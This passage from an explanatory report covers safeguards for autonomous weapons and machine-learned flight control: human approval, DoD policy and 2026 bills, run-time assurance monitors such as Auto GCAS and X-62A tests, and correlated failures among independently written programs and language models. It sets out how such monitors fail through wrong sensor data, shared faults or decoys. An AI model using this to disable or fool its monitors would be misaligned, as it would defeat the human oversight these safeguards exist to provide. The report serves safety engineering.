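Two other cases help test this. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending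 toward them.

| Case | Separate information | Time | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Almost none | About a minute | No launch, but the battery is hit if the threat is real |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None that exposed the false track | Very short | Automatic launch once the launchers were ready |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Ground radars and his own expectations | Minutes | No confirmed warning |
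| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Flight schedules, radio calls and the ship's own data | About seven minutes from takeoff | No launch, but the ship is hit if the threat is real |

The reply fits the first three cases well. Petrov could compare the satellite data with other information, which the Patriot crews could not do. The *Vincennes* is harder to explain, because its crew had more time and better information than the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the error came from the crew, not the computer. A person who must authorize a shot can refuse a machine's wrong proposal, but can also misread a correct display and approve a shot that the data did not support.

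Air defense also has no fully safe default. A crew that waits spares a friendly aircraft, but if the threat is real, the crew may lose its battery or the people it protects. A drone looking for a truck can usually return or crash in an empty field if nobody approves the attack. Human approval is therefore a more credible safeguard for a planned strike than for defense against a missile a minute away. The experiments suggest that even for a planned strike, the person approving it needs a reason to consult the separate information.

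### What the Pentagon requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

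The same directive limits each engagement to a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The second Patriot battery lacked a safe default of this kind. The value of the default depends on which part of the weapon detects that a limit has been exceeded. A separate timer, like the one that cuts a drone's motor, can detect that the time limit has passed whatever the targeting software does. If the targeting software has to detect that the weapon has left its area, the same fault could cause the violation and prevent its detection. The directive leaves that choice to designers. Because jamming could block an operator's input and so stop a weapon, commanders will be tempted to set wide limits.

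The directive relies mostly on predicting how weapons will behave. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that they function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Unlike the fuze standard or the nuclear criteria of 1968, the directive sets no numerical limit on failures, and a senior official oversees the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. It calls for an acceptable level of unintended engagements rather than zero, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

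Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by automatically intercepting sudden or massed attacks. The general requirements for testing and human judgment still apply to them. Patriot's anti-missile role fits this exemption closely. There is a practical case for the exemption, because nobody can approve dozens of interceptions one at a time. But it also removes a layer of review from the weapons whose operators have the least time to catch an error.

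The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) states in its eighth operational precept that weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand. A control entity can be software. The guide favors human control, but in one of its examples, launching the vehicle counts as authorization to fire. In another, a person gives consent when the vehicle is already on its way.

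The two examples differ greatly in how much they rely on the software. An operator who consents at launch approves criteria, such as a place, a time and a type of target, and has to predict how the software will apply them, while one who consents just before the shot can at least look at the target. For the YFQ-44A, the Air Force's rule that only a human decides on weapon release would be a much stronger safeguard if that decision came just before the shot.

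The guide is more demanding about stopping a mission. It recommends that the operator's means of aborting be separate from the AI software where feasible, and notes that this may require a separate command path to prevent common-cause failure. It also advises loading or energizing weapons as late as possible. These are physical safeguards, but the precepts are recommendations, and programs may depart from them if they document the reasons.

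### Revisions and bills in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. No news report of the update's release seems to have appeared by December, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

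Meanwhile, the military's targeting doctrine has moved toward less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, a revision approved in April describes current practice as a human initiating actions. It foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the future. But when people monitor a weapon instead of approving each shot, it fires unless someone intervenes, so hesitation no longer prevents the shot.

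Monitoring also requires someone to do it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all of the Pentagon's AI projects, and some were at an early stage.

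An enemy may also try to cause the error. In a June letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption with preventing manipulation designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. A decoy or false signal that deceives the targeting software may also deceive the operator if both rely on the same sensors. An accidental combination of faults killed the Tornado's crew, and an opponent could try to produce a similar one on purpose.

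Two Senate bills would put parts of the policy into law. Adam Schiff introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and require that commander's review before a weapon attacks previously unauthorized targets or substantially widens its area. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. This default is clear and does not depend on anyone's attention, but it would still let the weapon keep attacking a target selected earlier, even if a school bus had since stopped beside it.

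The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, sponsored by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would bar the use of AI in deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and make approvals of autonomous weapons expire after three years. It is weaker than the directive on two points. The directive exempts operator-supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks only from senior review, while the bill would also exempt them from its general policy of rigorous human oversight. The directive also requires every weapon to be designed to stay within its limits and to stop or ask its operator if it can't. The bill's wording appears to require this fallback only of weapons that aren't designed to stay within their limits, although a fallback is most useful when a weapon that is designed to do so fails.

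The Coons–Reed bill would also allow a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the defense secretary found, after a review, that it was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then gave Congress 30 days to object. The safety argument would then rest on the weapon's predicted behavior instead of human authorization. As usual with such arguments, the evidence would leave some conditions untested. This option is defensible where supervision adds little, as in the Tornado case, but only if the comparison covers the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

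Neither bill appears to have advanced. The official text of Schiff's bill records its referral to the Armed Services Committee, and the text that Coons published has no bill number. Congress often passes such provisions as part of the annual defense authorization act, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that negotiators were still working on a compromise version. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expire. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in the new Congress, which would put him in a good position to reintroduce his bill.

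## Machine-learned flight control with an automatic backup

A jet diving at the ground may leave a human reviewer only a few seconds to act. Run-time assurance automates the reviewer's job with a simple, verified monitor, which watches an unverified controller and switches to a safe backup when needed. The controller may be a neural network, a program that learned to fly from examples or simulated practice and that nobody can check line by line. Engineers then concentrate on verifying the monitor, the backup and the mechanism that switches between the two controllers.

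The unverified controller can also be a person, and much of the evidence for the method comes from human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts how his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

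### Simplex and the drone standard

Engineers usually credit the general design to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it in 2001 as Simplex. A high-performance controller operates the vehicle, and a simpler, verified one takes over when the vehicle comes close to breaking a safety condition. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 already used a version of this approach. Its main controller is complex and highly optimized, while a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

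In 2017, the standards body ASTM International included the idea in F3269, a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, a "pedigreed" safety monitor and one or more pedigreed recovery functions limit the behavior of a "non-pedigreed" function, which may be adaptive or unpredictable.

Much of the appeal for developers is that the controller is easier to change. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat safety verification after every change, and that verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex.

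### The switching rule

The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit, because recovery may be impossible afterward. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state is everything that matters for the vehicle's motion, such as its position, speed and direction. The allowed set, A, contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The safe set, S, contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle in A from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in A because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside S because no brakes can stop it in time.

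Let x be the current state and u the command that the controller wants to give. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the Simplex rule in this form:

- If the state predicted to follow from x and u is in S, send u to the aircraft.
- Otherwise, send the backup's command.

The proof that an aircraft starting in S stays in S is by induction. Suppose the aircraft is in S at some step. If the controller's command would lead to another state in S, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise the backup takes over and keeps the aircraft in S, because S consists of the states from which the backup can stay within the limits indefinitely. Either way, the aircraft is in S at the next step. The proof holds however the controller computes u, but it assumes that the monitor correctly measures x and predicts the next state, and that the backup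 flies as modeled.

Engineers can work out S in advance for a simple vehicle. A car moving at speed v toward a wall at distance d, with brakes that slow it at rate a, is in S if v² ≤ 2ad. An aircraft has many more variables, so this calculation is often intractable. The monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver repeatedly during the flight, checking each time that it would succeed if it started at that moment.

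No computer can simulate a maneuver forever, so each simulation has to end in a state that engineers already know to be safe. For a car, that state can be a full stop. A fixed-wing aircraft's backup maneuver might end in a circle at a safe height, because the aircraft cannot stop in the air. The forecast becomes less accurate as the simulated maneuver gets longer.

Some designs also drop the requirement to verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding. Dropping the requirement lets engineers use a more capable backup, but it makes the safety argument depend even more on the checking program.

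### A dive at 250 meters per second

Suppose a learned controller puts a jet into a 45-degree dive at 250 meters per second, and the backup is a 5 g pull-up. Gravity cancels up to 1 g of the pull, so a cautious engineer counts on 4 g to bend the flight path upward. The radius of the curve is then

250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m,

and the height lost before the jet is level is

1,590 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 m.

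The jet is also descending at 250 × sin 45°, or about 180 meters per second. If the backup needs one second to roll the wings level and begin the pull, the jet loses another 180 meters. The monitor must therefore act before the jet drops below about 650 meters above the ground. The same calculation for other dive angles, with each loss rounded up to the next ten meters, gives the following heights.

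| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in a one-second delay | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 220 m | 130 m | 350 m |
| 45° | 470 m | 180 m | 650 m |
| 60° | 800 m | 220 m | 1,020 m |

Below the height in the last column, the jet has left S but is still in A, because it has not hit anything. The boundary works like the destruct line on a test range, except that crossing it does not destroy the aircraft.

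The calculation uses speed, angle, pull, delay and height, but not the reason the controller dived. The result is 650 m whether a pilot fainted, a network misread a cloud or someone tampered with the software. Engineers can therefore set the probability of a bad dive to 1, as fuze analysts do with a false trigger.

The controller can still affect safety if it has weakened the backup beforehand. A jet cannot pull 5 g if it has lost too much speed or its control surfaces are damaged. The monitor must therefore treat low speed as a danger in itself, and the controller must have no way to switch off the monitor or the backup.

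### Auto GCAS in service

Auto GCAS makes the same kind of calculation over real terrain. It combines the jet's position and performance with a digital map of the ground and predicts the jet's path. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls a nominal 5 g until the jet is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

The developers tested the backup by deliberately creating demands on it. Air Combat Command reports that the test program ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 560 demands. If a controller endangered the jet once in 100 flights, the risk of a crash would be at most about one in 56,000 flights, provided that real demands resembled the staged ones. If it endangered the jet on every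 flight, the bound would be one in 560, which would be intolerable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that run-time assurance should add to some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

The system entered service on US F-16s in late 2014. The latest US government total appears to be from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, lists a higher total of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those numbers when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also about to install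 it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Deciding what counts as a save takes judgment, because the pilot might have recovered without help. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure only of the one in Alaska in 2020.

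A count of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even if the system had worked in all 12 of the F-16 emergencies that Lockheed Martin counts and had never failed in another, that record would not rule out a failure rate as high as 22%. The staged fly-ups are much stronger statistical evidence. But the saves show, as tests cannot, that the method worked when the pilot was really unconscious or disoriented and nobody had planned the dive.

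### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The Air Force has flown learned controllers mainly on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that its Test Pilot School uses to test flight controls. Machine learning had long been off limits for such tests because of the risk and the lack of an independent means of control, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The X-62A already had such a means. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft in a safe operating range. The Air Force left them unchanged when it upgraded the jet in 2022 to run learned programs.

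In the best-known tests, made public in 2024, learned agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently with a switch, which they never had to use during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the agents in those conditions, but the dogfights did not test the switch or the pilots' judgment.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight called Have Leash and shows how planners might layer safeguards around a neural network. The network flies an aircraft back into formation with another jet. A run-time monitor prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a boundary, safety trips limit the part of the flight envelope it may use, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The planners also restrict the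 flight to clear weather and set a minimum altitude high enough to rule out hitting terrain. Some tests would replace the network with a scripted controller that can steer toward a limit on purpose, so testers can check the monitor without waiting for the network to make a mistake.

Pilots did much the same on the real X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on a filter that smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to breach the safety limits. Fourteen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, and the tests used a human pilot, not a learned agent. The use of a human pilot is a lesser limitation because the filter's guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands, but an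 agent could produce rapid or unusual sequences of commands that no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier put a learned controller behind this kind of filter in a simulation, using a model of the X-62.

The learned agents have since taken on more of the mission. In 2026 the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports. People had locked on to the targets in the earlier dogfights, but this time the AI did so itself, using live infrared data. A parallel program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran another company's agent with safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within its operators' limits, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The results most useful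 for a safety case would be how often those rules took effect and whether testers triggered them deliberately, but the Air Force does not appear to have published either.

Testing has also spread to standard fighters. In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 under a program called VENOM, and the pilot aboard could use a switch to change between human and AI control, according to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026). The program is meant to prepare for uncrewed jets like the YFQ-44A. Those jets have no seat for a safety pilot, so the automatic layers will have to provide more of the protection than they have in any of these flights.

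### The deterministic checkpoint

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide to the safety of unmanned systems calls this idea a "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which an operator or a program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and decides whether to step in. The guide recommends limits on how long an autonomous function may run, where it may run and how it may move the vehicle. Where no person can supervise the function, developers should consider checkpoints that enforce those limits during operation. The guide gives ASTM F3269 as its example.

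A deterministic checkpoint is attractive because it always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify it even if they can't verify the software it checks. The guide also warns that test results become invalid if a machine keeps learning after the tests, which is another reason to keep the checkpoint outside the learning software.

This is a fairly weak form of official adoption, because the guide is only advisory and its definition covers a human who approves each plan as well as an automatic monitor. A program office could claim to have a checkpoint while relying on an operator as poorly informed as the Patriot crew.

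The military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, may give developers a stronger incentive to use a monitor and backup. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper by Navy safety engineers, explains that the standard grades software by how much control it has over a hazard. If software could cause a catastrophe and acts autonomously, developers must analyze its code in detail, which would probably be impossible for a learned function. That requirement doesn't apply if the design is redundant and tolerates faults. The paper therefore advises developers to reduce the authority of learned software until better methods of analysis exist. Adding a monitor and backup is one way to do so, but the less strict grade is justified only to the extent that the safeguard is separate from the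 software.

### Wrong data and false alarms

A monitor that is free of faults, or "possibly perfect" in reliability theory, can still fail if its input data are wrong. In the worked example, suppose the jet's height reading is 200 m too high. When the monitor acts at a reading of 650 m, the jet is actually at 450 m. The jet loses 180 m during the delay and begins the pull-up at 270 m, but the maneuver needs 470 m. The jet hits the ground even though every program worked as written.

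An accident in Taiwan in January 2026 shows how one fault could both endanger an aircraft and disable its backup. An F-16V disappeared off the east coast at night after its pilot reported that the mission computer had malfunctioned and that he could not see his flight path or tell his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, and the air force urged the United States to install it faster. But a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) said that the system takes its data from the mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed. If he was right, Auto GCAS would not have helped in this emergency, even though it can protect a pilot who has passed out.

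The case for installing it remains strong, because pilots pass out more often than such faults coincide with a loss of control. NOWnews reports that a month earlier another Taiwanese F-16 pilot had blacked out and dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him.

Designers can allow for errors in the data by making the monitor act earlier. To tolerate a height error of 200 m, the monitor in the example would have to act at 850 m instead of 650 m. But a pilot who plans to dive to 750 m and then pull up is in no danger, and the monitor would now interrupt that dive every time. Engineers call this a nuisance activation. It can ruin an attack or a low-level flight, and an unexpected 5 g pull could endanger a nearby aircraft. It also gives pilots a reason to turn the system off.

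Auto GCAS limits the problem by waiting until the last moment and by letting the pilot override it. The override makes sense for a pilot who can see that the terrain map is wrong. A learned controller should not have one, because the monitor would then protect only against mistakes that the controller also detected. With nobody aboard to correct a false alarm, an uncrewed jet needs a more accurate monitor than a crewed one, or its operators must accept more interrupted missions.

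### Dangers that no instrument measures

Run-time assurance works for ground collisions because height, speed and angle are physical quantities, and because climbing away is nearly always safe. In combat, climbing can be dangerous. A jet hiding from a missile battery behind a ridge may be safer staying low. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the X-62A also flew an AI agent trained to evade missiles, with test pilots aboard to disengage it. Disengaging the agent is a good backup over a test range, where nobody is firing real missiles, but in a real attack it could get the aircraft shot down.

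The first condition is the greater obstacle for weapons. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the safety limit is that two aircraft must stay at least 30 meters apart, which a monitor can check by subtracting one position from the other. No similar calculation can distinguish a farmer's pickup from an identical one carrying soldiers. They have the same size, speed and temperature, and differ only in who is inside and what those people are doing.

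Nagy and Sivapragasam built their study around an invented case of this kind. Two robots carry hazardous packages to a specific person on a busy street. They navigate by GPS until they are close, then a neural network takes over and identifies the recipient by image recognition. Other people nearby look very similar from the side, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. A monitor could keep the robots on their route and prevent the network from taking over too early. But to prevent a wrong delivery, it would have to recognize the right person, which is the task nobody could verify in the first place. A second network could check the first, but then the safety argument would rest on how well two learned programs behave and on whether both would mistake the same lookalike for the recipient.

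Researchers are extending run-time checks beyond collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus on the vehicle's own safety. It evaluates a method that also checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These checks are useful, but a computer can still express all of them as positions and quantities.

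Commanders can replace some judgments about what a target is with a check of where it is by drawing a boundary. If they believe that only enemy vehicles are inside a certain area, a monitor can block any weapon release outside it, and engineers can test that monitor thoroughly. This protects everyone outside the area from the targeting software. The monitor does not protect an ambulance that drives in after the commanders draw the boundary. The crew's safety then depends on the software recognizing the ambulance or on a person withholding consent to fire.

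## Whether separate safeguards fail separately

A program that checks another program adds protection only if the two tend to fail on different occasions. Fuze designers multiply the failure rates of two locks only after searching for anything the locks share, such as a wire or a housing. Two programs written by separate teams may share no parts, and in the 1980s many software engineers assumed that such programs would also fail independently.

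N-version programming relied on that assumption. Several teams write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the railway's signals turned red. Neither system could catch an error that both programs made in the same way.

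### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a task that came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

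The students could consult any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program that had already run on several million cases. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

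The programs were very reliable individually, but they often failed on the same inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number would have been about 127. Knight and Leveson calculated that the gap was 100.51 standard deviations, where anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

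They found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle. They remembered that the points are in line if the angle is zero but forgot that they are also in line if it is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail. A shared teacher cannot explain such overlaps, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

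By the same counts, redundancy still helped a good deal. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, which is about 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but it was right the other 98% of the time. Knight and Leveson later reported that a vote among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 600, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overstated the system's safety.

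### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of N-version programming, objected strongly, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, not N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

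Knight and Leveson answered criticism of their programs' quality by noting that the programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs might have been unusually hard. The critics also considered 200 acceptance test cases far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that a separate study by Shimeall and Leveson had found extensive testing unlikely to reveal the faults that make programs fail together. One possible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

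Avizienis and Lyu also thought a six-page specification left too little room for the programs to differ. Their own experiment at UCLA used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that the extra pages made the UCLA programs more alike by prescribing algorithms and data structures.

The critics' main evidence was that their experiment had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. This count is weak evidence about joint failure, because Knight and Leveson had found that faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. They also could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

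Joseph pointed out that if two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, a voter comparing them can still detect the failure. This is very useful for a railway signal that turns red whenever the programs disagree, but of little use for flight control, because the aircraft still needs a correct command. The voter can't detect the failure when the only output is a yes or a no, such as whether to launch an interceptor, because two programs that are both wrong must then agree.

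Replication did more than these exchanges to resolve the dispute. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports on 20 programs that a NASA-led team, including Kelly, one of the critics, ran on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the team used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

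All these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their formal conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They objected to calculating a system's reliability as though separately written programs failed independently, and the evidence for that objection is strong. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

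Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written independently need not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

Competent programmers might write many different programs to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those possible programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult x is. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

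Now pick two programs at random. On a given input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x)², because the authors worked separately. Averaging this over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero, and p² is the right answer, only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

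Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% × 10% of inputs, or once in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or once in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would give once in a million, which is a hundred times too low. The other 99% of the true rate comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs.

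The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row below, a single program fails once in 1,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard input | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the other program adds nothing. Testing each program separately would not distinguish these cases, because the individual failure rate is the same in all of them. Testers would have to count joint failures, which in aviation are too rare to measure, as Butler and Finelli argued.

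Adding programs to a majority vote helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical distribution of difficulty in which a single program fails once in 5,000 inputs. A majority vote would need 17 programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs, compared with five if failures were independent. Voting can even do worse than a single program. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time. Safeguards that can each stop the system alone do not have this problem, because adding one can only make a dangerous failure less likely, although it may cause more false alarms.

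The formula describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may have no failures in common, but engineers would need to know this is true of the pair they are using.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood traced joint failures to variation in operating conditions. For example, two identical locks from different factories may both be safe at room temperature but likely to break in a fire. If one has broken, a fire is more likely, and so the other is more likely to have broken too.

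### Making safeguards different on purpose

If the same inputs are hard for everyone who uses a given method, designers can try using different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Let θA be the difficulty of an input for programs written by method A, and θB its difficulty for programs written by method B. The probability that both fail is then

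pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes the pair safer than independence would imply. For example, if method A has trouble only with very fast targets and method B only with very slow ones, no target is hard for both, even though neither method is reliable by itself.

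The strong and weak links in a nuclear weapon come close to this ideal. As long as both heat up together, the weak link melts before the temperature is high enough to defeat the strong link. Sandia's engineers knew this because they understood how both parts respond to heat. Engineers rarely know as much about two programs, so they can seldom tell whether a difference in method will produce a negative covariance or only a smaller positive one.

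Deliberate differences can still be worth having, even if nobody can quantify the benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that positive covariance is more likely in practice, but that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case.

This question matters more in practice now that language models have made programs cheap to write. Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. Developers also have language models check each other's answers, and one might hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

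The evidence so far is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

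The 60% figure relates most closely to Joseph's point about voting. If two models are both wrong, a checker that only compares their answers will notice the problem in 40% of cases. The figure is not the probability that one model fails when another does, so it cannot replace the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key could account for some of the agreement, since two models that gave the correct answer would then count as sharing an error. Even so, a developer should not treat the fact that two models come from different companies as evidence that they fail independently.

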